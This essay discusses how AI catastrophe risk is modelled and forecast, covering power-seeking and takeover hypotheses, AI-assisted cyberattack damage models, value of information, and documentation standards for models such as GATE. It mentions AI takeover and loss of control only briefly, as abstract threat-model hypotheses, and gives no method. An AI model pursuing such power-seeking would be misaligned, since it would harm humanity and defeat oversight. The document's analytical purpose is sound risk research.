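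*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong, when it might be better to list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. This choice can change the estimate a lot. If safety requires five things, each with a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the probability of getting all five is only 59 percent. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answered a similar criticism by pointing out that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. Both kinds of list are legitimate, and if a forecaster gets very different answers from them, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

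A model can include several routes to catastrophe instead of assuming one. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a network of hypotheses that builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means information about the first changes the probability of the second. The inputs include progress in hardware, analogies with human evolution and the effects of safety research. These inputs affect hypotheses about when high-level AI arrives and how abruptly it improves, which in turn affect the probabilities of several kinds of failure, including a takeover by one system or a coalition and a more gradual loss of control.

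In this network, one hypothesis can affect several routes at once. For example, if AI systems act as agents, they are more likely to try to improve themselves, which makes a fast takeoff more likely and changes the probability of catastrophe. Forecasters who estimate a list of steps separately leave out such shared causes unless they remember to allow for them.

The MTAIR team based the map on a literature review and discussions with experts. It also planned to ask experts for probabilities and calculate the results by Monte Carlo sampling. The software can take these numbers, but the project's main product is the map. A map can show that people disagree about takeoff speed and safety research, but numbers are needed to tell which disagreement matters more.

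Another analysis allowed for AI alignment being solved either before or after dangerous AI arrives. This change to the model's structure alone cut the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Models of misuse can draw on more data, since criminals already attack computer networks. For SaferAI, a research organisation, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method. Each model has the form

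yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The team first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate every input for a world without useful AI. It then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks.

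Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the answers for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They then discussed one another's reasoning and estimated again. Each expert had to consider 50 cases per round, because there were ten inputs and five benchmark tasks. That was too much work to repeat for every model, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different experts.

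Each simulation run took all its inputs from a single expert. This preserves the correlation between one person's answers, which Bates's method removed.

Murray and colleagues measured sensitivity with Borgonovo's delta and concluded that all four inputs contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total damage. This result is harder to interpret because each run draws its inputs from one expert. A very high number of attackers may indicate which expert the run used, and therefore what the other inputs are likely to be, so an input can have a high delta partly because it is correlated with the others.

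They also used Shapley values to divide the increase in damage due to AI among the inputs, which is different from dividing up the uncertainty. Because the model multiplies its inputs, they worked with logarithms, so the shares depend only on the factors by which the inputs grew. If AI raised the number of attackers 1.5-fold and doubled the probability of success, and nothing else changed, the probability of success would have a 63 percent share. No input dominated across the nine models, and attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of them.

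The choice of expert mattered a great deal. In the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The distribution based on the human answers was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile.

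The width of a range can even reverse a result. In two of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Claude's answers suggested that clumsy AI tools might get in an attacker's way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates for the world without AI. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

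Suppose the most likely number of attacks is 2. If the range is 1 to 20, the mean is 4.8. Narrowing the range to 1 to 4 lowers the mean by more than half, to 2.2, even though the most likely number is still 2. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### What would be worth finding out?

An input can cause most of the uncertainty in an estimate without being worth studying. The value of information measures how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first:

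value of information = expected loss if deciding now − expected loss if deciding after learning

In the two-step example with independent probabilities, suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1 and a policy that would prevent it causes a loss of 0.2. The mean risk is 0.25, so a government that has to decide now should adopt the policy and accept the loss of 0.2. If it used the median risk of 0.09 instead, it would reject the policy and face an expected loss of 0.25.

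Now suppose the government can learn the first probability before deciding. If it is 0.9, the risk is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the government adopts the policy and takes a loss of 0.2. If it is 0.1, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the government rejects the policy and its expected loss is 0.05. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss falls from 0.2 to 0.125, and the information is worth 0.075.

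Learning the second probability as well would lower the expected loss only to 0.0975. If the two probabilities always moved together, learning the first would lower the loss to 0.105, and learning the second would not lower it further.

The value also depends on the cost of the policy.

| Cost of the policy | Decision now | Decision after learning the first probability | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
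| 0.04 | Adopt | Adopt in both cases | 0 |
| 0.2 | Adopt | Adopt only if it is 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | Reject | Adopt only if it is 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | Reject | Reject in both cases | 0 |

The rows describe different decisions under the same uncertainty, so the first-order index of the first probability is 0.38 in every row. Bates makes the related point that many measures against AI risk are cheap enough to be worth taking whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or 10 percent. The dispute over the right average has no practical importance for those measures, but it matters for expensive ones, such as giving up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI.

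The same test applies to research on why people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger work together, a method called adversarial collaboration. A question that divides the two camps is interesting to anyone who wants to understand the dispute, but it is valuable to a government only if some answer would change what it does.

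These figures are upper limits on what a real study is worth, because they assume that the government learns the exact probability. The results would also have to arrive before the decision they are meant to inform. By Bates's comparison, it is most informative to learn whether people could stop a power-seeking AI, but the most direct evidence would come from trying to stop one that had already been built.

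## What should a model's documentation record?

A user who changes several parameters at once needs to know how the parameters depend on one another. Published AI risk models usually come with a default value and a short explanation for each parameter, which is enough for changing one at a time, but their documentation includes much less about these dependencies.

### What to record for each parameter

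The documentation should put all the equations in one place, next to a list of every symbol, and the symbols should match the names in the code. For example, the Pardee Center's *Understanding the Equations* uses the program's own names wherever possible to document International Futures, a large model of long-term global development. Readers can then go straight from an equation to the code.

Each parameter then needs a record of its own.

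| Entry | What the user learns from it |
|---|---|
| Meaning and unit | Exactly what the number measures, and at what date |
| Default, range and distribution | Which values the modeller finds plausible, and how plausible |
| Source | Whether someone measured the value or guessed it |
| Assumed correlations | Which other parameters to reconsider |
| Derived quantities | Which intermediate results the parameter helps to set |
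| Recalibration | What the model refits so that it still matches present data |
| Feedback | Whether a higher value strengthens or weakens a loop, and where progress starts to accelerate |
| Combinations to avoid | Where the equations or the solver stop working |

Derived quantities and recalibration are the easiest entries to forget, because the modeller already knows how the code works. GATE has examples of both. In that model, extra training compute automates more tasks only above a threshold, which users can't set directly. They set the effective compute for full automation, the size of the largest training run at the start, and a "FLOP gap fraction". In powers of ten, the definition in Epoch AI's documentation implies

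threshold = full automation − fraction × (full automation − largest run)

With the defaults, the threshold is 36.5 − 0.55 × (36.5 − 25.7) = 30.6. If a user raises the requirement for full automation to 41, the top of Epoch AI's range, the threshold rises about a hundredfold, to 32.6. If a user makes the largest training run ten times larger because a company has trained a bigger model, the threshold rises 3.5-fold, although the tasks are no harder than before.

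GATE also refits a constant so that present spending on hardware research produces the observed growth in chip efficiency, 27.5 percent a year. If a user raises present spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, it then takes ten times as much money to produce the same growth, so any given amount of later spending produces growth about 28 percent slower than before. A user who raises this input to represent a larger research budget would therefore slow chip progress in the model rather than speed it up.

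### A sample record

The table gives these entries for three parameters of Kwa's model for METR. The thresholds apply when AI already does nearly all research tasks, and α is the return to labour.

| | Automation slowness, 1/v | Starting automation, f | Difficulty of software progress, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Natural log of the growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50 to 73 percent | Share of AI research tasks that AI could do in January 2026 | How quickly software improvements get harder to find |
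| Range | 1.5 to 4.2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Distribution | Triangular, peak not stated | Triangular, peak not stated | Triangular, peak not stated |
| Source | Educated guess; David Rein prefers 2.1 to 4.2 | Educated guess | Educated guess |
| Correlations in the model | None | None | None |
| Correlations to consider | With f, if both estimates rely on the same reports of AI's usefulness | With 1/v, for the same reason | With the returns to labour and compute, because past data constrain their ratio to β |
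| What the model has to refit | Effective compute for 50 percent automation | The same, and the scale of research output | Nothing, if software efficiency starts at 1 |
| Effect of a higher value on feedback | Weaker | Stronger at first | Weaker |
| Where feedback alone would accelerate progress | Below 1.17, if α = 0.35 and β = 0.3 | No threshold | Below 0.23, if α = 0.35 and slowness is 1.5 |
| Do not use for | Takeoff after AI automates research | The same | The same |

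The refitting row explains why automation slowness also affects the period before half of the tasks are automated, although Kwa defines it by the step from 50 to 73 percent. If AI could do 25 percent of tasks in January 2026, reaching 50 percent takes about 5 times as much effective compute at a slowness of 1.5 and about 100 times as much at 4.2.

The written note also leaves out the peaks of the distributions, which affect the results. Kwa found that slowness has to exceed 3.6 to push the median date into 2036 without a contribution from β. The chance that slowness exceeds 3.6 is 6 percent if its distribution peaks at 2, and 19 percent if it peaks at 3.5. The peaks must already be in the code, so adding them to the note would take a minute.

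### What to record about the analysis

Someone who wants to check a sensitivity analysis needs a second set of records.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Output | Its exact definition, and any condition on the forecast |
| Method | How the analyst varied the parameters, and what the others did meanwhile |
| Runs | The total, and the number at each setting |
| Sampling error | An interval for every median, probability or index |
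| Seed | The number that makes the random draws repeatable |
| Version | The code, the input file and the date of any projections |
| Failed runs | How many, at which parameter values, and what the analyst did with them |
| Structure | Alternative equations that the analyst tried, with their results |

Kwa's note gives two median dates for 99 percent automation, late 2032 at the top and mid-2032 further down. It gives no sampling error or seed, so readers can't tell whether the difference comes from chance, a change in the code or a mistake. According to the note, its graphs show 40 trajectories. If the median also came from 40 runs, and the dates were roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, its standard error would be about five months, enough to explain the difference. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would be about nine days.

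The definition of the output can be unclear even to the forecasters. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The project's supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they didn't. The project now uses dates that assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone comparing the forecasters' earlier dates might have mistaken this difference in definition for a disagreement about parameters.

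A version label should identify the inputs as well as the code. The Full Takeoff Model reads its parameters from a separate spreadsheet, so the same code can give different results if the spreadsheet changes. The mid-2026 AI Futures Model had new equations but still used projections of computing power and staff from December 2025, although one forecaster had since come to expect more investment.

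Kwa's note documents his model's structure well. It lists how his equations differ from those of the AI Futures Model and gives his reasons. It would be even better if it also showed how much each difference changes the forecast date.

### What existing standards require

Ecologists have worked on documenting models for longer than AI forecasters have, and their best-known standard is ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details). They developed it for agent-based models, which simulate many individual animals, people or firms, but Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* that most of it would suit any simulation. An ODD description has seven parts, covering the model's purpose, variables, order of calculations, design concepts, starting state, input data and detailed equations. Grimm and colleagues also suggest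 explaining where every parameter value came from.

One motto for model documentation is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Modellers tend to describe the simpler version in their heads, often with too little detail for anyone else to rebuild the model. The same habit could leave recalibration steps out of the documentation for an AI risk model, because modellers rarely think of a fitted constant as part of the model.

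*Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020) adds a checklist for sensitivity analysis. The checklist includes the parameters and ranges, the outputs, the sampling method, whether the analysis was local or global, the settings of the rest of the model, and the software. It has no entry for interactions or correlations. An analyst could change one parameter at a time, report everything on the list, and never mention that two of the parameters interact.

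The supplement makes two other recommendations that would help AI forecasters. One is to try to "break" the model by looking for settings where it stops reproducing what it is supposed to explain. The other is to separate facts the modeller used to fit the model from facts the model predicted independently. For example, the AI Futures Model reproduces present coding uplift because its developers fitted it to their estimate of that uplift, so the match is no evidence for the model.

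TRACE stands for "transparent and comprehensive model evaludation" (a blend of "evaluation" and "validation"). It covers the whole history of a model, including the tests of its data, code and results. *Towards better modelling and decision support* (2014) presents it as a tool for planning and doing this work as well as documenting it. Sensitivity analysis goes under its heading for model analysis, but there is no separate heading for interactions.

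The European Commission was more explicit in its 2009 guidelines on impact assessment, telling analysts to explore how the results respond to key parameters and how those parameters interact. This instruction is better than a list of methods because an analyst can't follow it by changing one parameter at a time.

Health economists have the most useful advice on correlation. In 2012 a task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, recommended that modellers consider correlations between parameters and warned that a lack of evidence about a correlation doesn't justify assuming independence. CHEERS, a widely used checklist for reporting economic evaluations in medicine, covers the value, range, source and distribution of each input but has no item on interactions.

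Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 for models that inform policy. Auditors look for unstated assumptions, check whether anyone has inflated or played down the uncertainty to suit a purpose, and consider whether the model addresses the right question. They also expect a global sensitivity analysis, which can detect interactions between parameters. Of these standards, sensitivity auditing had the best chance of catching the missing diminishing returns in the *AI 2027* timelines model, because auditors look for assumptions that have no parameter. But auditing relies on judgement, so two auditors might find different problems.

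A forecaster could combine the parameter records from ODD and CHEERS, the health economists' rule on correlation and the Commission's instruction on interactions. Recalibration would still need its own entry, because the ODD supplement covers how the modeller originally calibrated the model but not what the model refits each time a user changes a value.

### The documentation of current AI models

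GATE's documentation is the most thorough of the four on sources. Nearly every parameter has a default, a unit and a paragraph explaining the estimate, and most also have a range. Readers can often repeat the calculation, and doing so reveals several inconsistencies.

| Subject | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to risk, η | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | The explanation ends with an average of 2 |
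| Returns to scale in research, λ | Default of 0.14 | Lowest value of 0.25 |
| Setting the research "wedge" to 5 | Cuts research investment by a fifth | The formula divides investment by 5, which cuts it by four fifths |
| Expanding capital very quickly | Wastes about 70 percent of the investment | The formula implies about 30 percent |

Most of these are probably slips in the text. They won't affect a user who keeps the defaults, but they can mislead someone who samples the parameters. The range for λ probably describes one of the two factors multiplied to produce it, so the true minimum would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. An analyst who took the range literally would never draw a value as low as the default. The returns to software research matter even more, because Epoch AI counts them among the most important parameters.

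Some symbols also change between the equations and the tables, such as the discount rate, which is β in one and δ in the other. Epoch AI doesn't list the parameter ranges in which the model's predictions become unreliable. It identified the most important parameters from experience with the model, and it still plans to publish a sensitivity analysis.

The AI Futures Model has a long explanation on its website, but Kwa complained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he couldn't find an index of variables or a single block of equations for the whole model. Many of the equations were in drop-down sections, which made it hard to move between them and the text. He had Claude compile a summary, but it left some terms undefined, perhaps because Claude couldn't read the whole page.

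A developer replied that readers' opinions of the format varied widely, and offered "a Big Table of every equation" and another of every symbol. The developer also pointed to a basic sensitivity analysis, checkboxes that switch off some features, and the five main sliders, which control the most influential parameters. These help a user decide where to start, but they don't show which sliders the user should move together.

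Kwa then visited the project's office, talked to two of the developers for about an hour, and wrote his own summary of the equations. Another reply pointed out that his summary omitted the limits on research taste, which make taste improve more slowly than his formula implies once AI is far beyond human ability. If an experienced modeller can miss this after an hour with the developers, other users will miss it too. *Summary ODD* (Grimm 2020) recommends writing the full description first, ideally having others read it, and then summarising it.

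Documentation can suit readers with different tastes without leaving out the tables. The Pardee Center's *Understanding the Modeling Approach* offers several ways to understand International Futures, including causal diagrams, equations, code and data. The AI Futures Project could likewise keep its explanations and add the tables for people who want to change the model.

Publishing a model's code helps, but it isn't enough by itself. The critic traced the Full Takeoff Model's early investment surge by reading the code Epoch AI had published. But the notes accompanying that code describe it as a work in progress that needs cleaning up, and advise people not to look at it yet.

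### Rebuilding GATE from its paper and website

One way to test documentation is to have somebody rebuild the model without seeing the code. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes such a test from February 2026, in which a staff member asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a working copy of GATE's interactive website. The agent had the academic paper, the original website with its documentation, descriptions of the graphs and a range for each parameter. Only a handful of collaborators had access to GATE's code, so the agent was unlikely to have seen it.

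The agent produced a working website, but many of its predictions differed greatly from GATE's. Its predicted growth in gross world product was far too low, starting at 5 to 6 percent a year, falling to 3 percent as automation increased, and returning to 5 to 6 percent around full automation. The website also lacked some features, such as a way to compare two sets of parameters.

The staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes on the attempt and guessed that a person familiar with the paper would need several days. The forecast was that AI had a 10 percent chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50 percent by late 2027 or early 2028. The hardest part was probably GATE's unstable solver.

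This is weak evidence about the documentation. The purpose was to test the AI, and a poor copy could result from a missing equation, the agent's mistakes or the solver. No person attempted the same task for comparison. Repeating the test with a stronger agent would give better evidence about the documentation, because the agent's mistakes would be less likely to explain a failure.

It would also help to have several people or agents rebuild the model separately. If their copies differ at a particular step, the description of that step is probably ambiguous. If the copies match one another but not the original, the documentation probably differs from the code.

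To find that step, users need a reference run, which is a complete set of published inputs with the intermediate results for each year. For GATE, these results would include effective compute, the share of tasks automated, investment and output. Someone whose copy gives the wrong growth rate could then see whether the error first appears in the compute equations, the automation curve or the choice of investment. A reference run would also let users check that a new version of the code gives the same results as the old one.

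### The cost, and what to do first

These records take time that modellers could spend on the model. An ODD description of an ordinary agent-based model is 5 to 10 pages long. The AI Futures Project delayed its mid-2026 update partly because it needed time to implement and document the changes. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his whole model, which has eight parameters. If each parameter record takes 20 minutes, documenting those eight would take less than three hours, but documenting the 33 parameters in the early-2026 AI Futures Model would take 11 hours.

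Modellers also get little reward for this work. *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making* (2010), which introduced TRACE, found that ecologists had long ago identified the elements of good practice but widely ignored them. It suggested a lack of incentives as one possible reason. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends keeping a notebook during the work, as laboratory scientists do, and compiling the documentation from it. This should take less work than reconstructing the reasons for a guess months later, when the modeller may have forgotten them.

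When time is short, the modeller should first save the code, inputs and random seed under a version label, and define the output in a sentence. This takes minutes, and without it nobody can reliably recover the exact version later. The modeller should then list the equations and symbols. An AI can draft these lists from the code, but the modeller has to check them.

The modeller can then write full records for the few parameters that matter most to each output, and for any others that feed the same derived quantities. The rest can have one line each until somebody needs more. The documentation should carry the same version label as the code, because the two stop matching over time. The Pardee Center's *Computer Code Investigation* warns that the code it displays to users may be older than the current model, since the project extracts it only periodically.

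A model's documentation can list the surveys, benchmarks and experts behind the estimates and record which parameters rely on each. This is quicker than writing a note on all 528 pairs among 33 parameters. If five parameters depend on the same staff survey, a user who stops trusting that survey knows which five to change.
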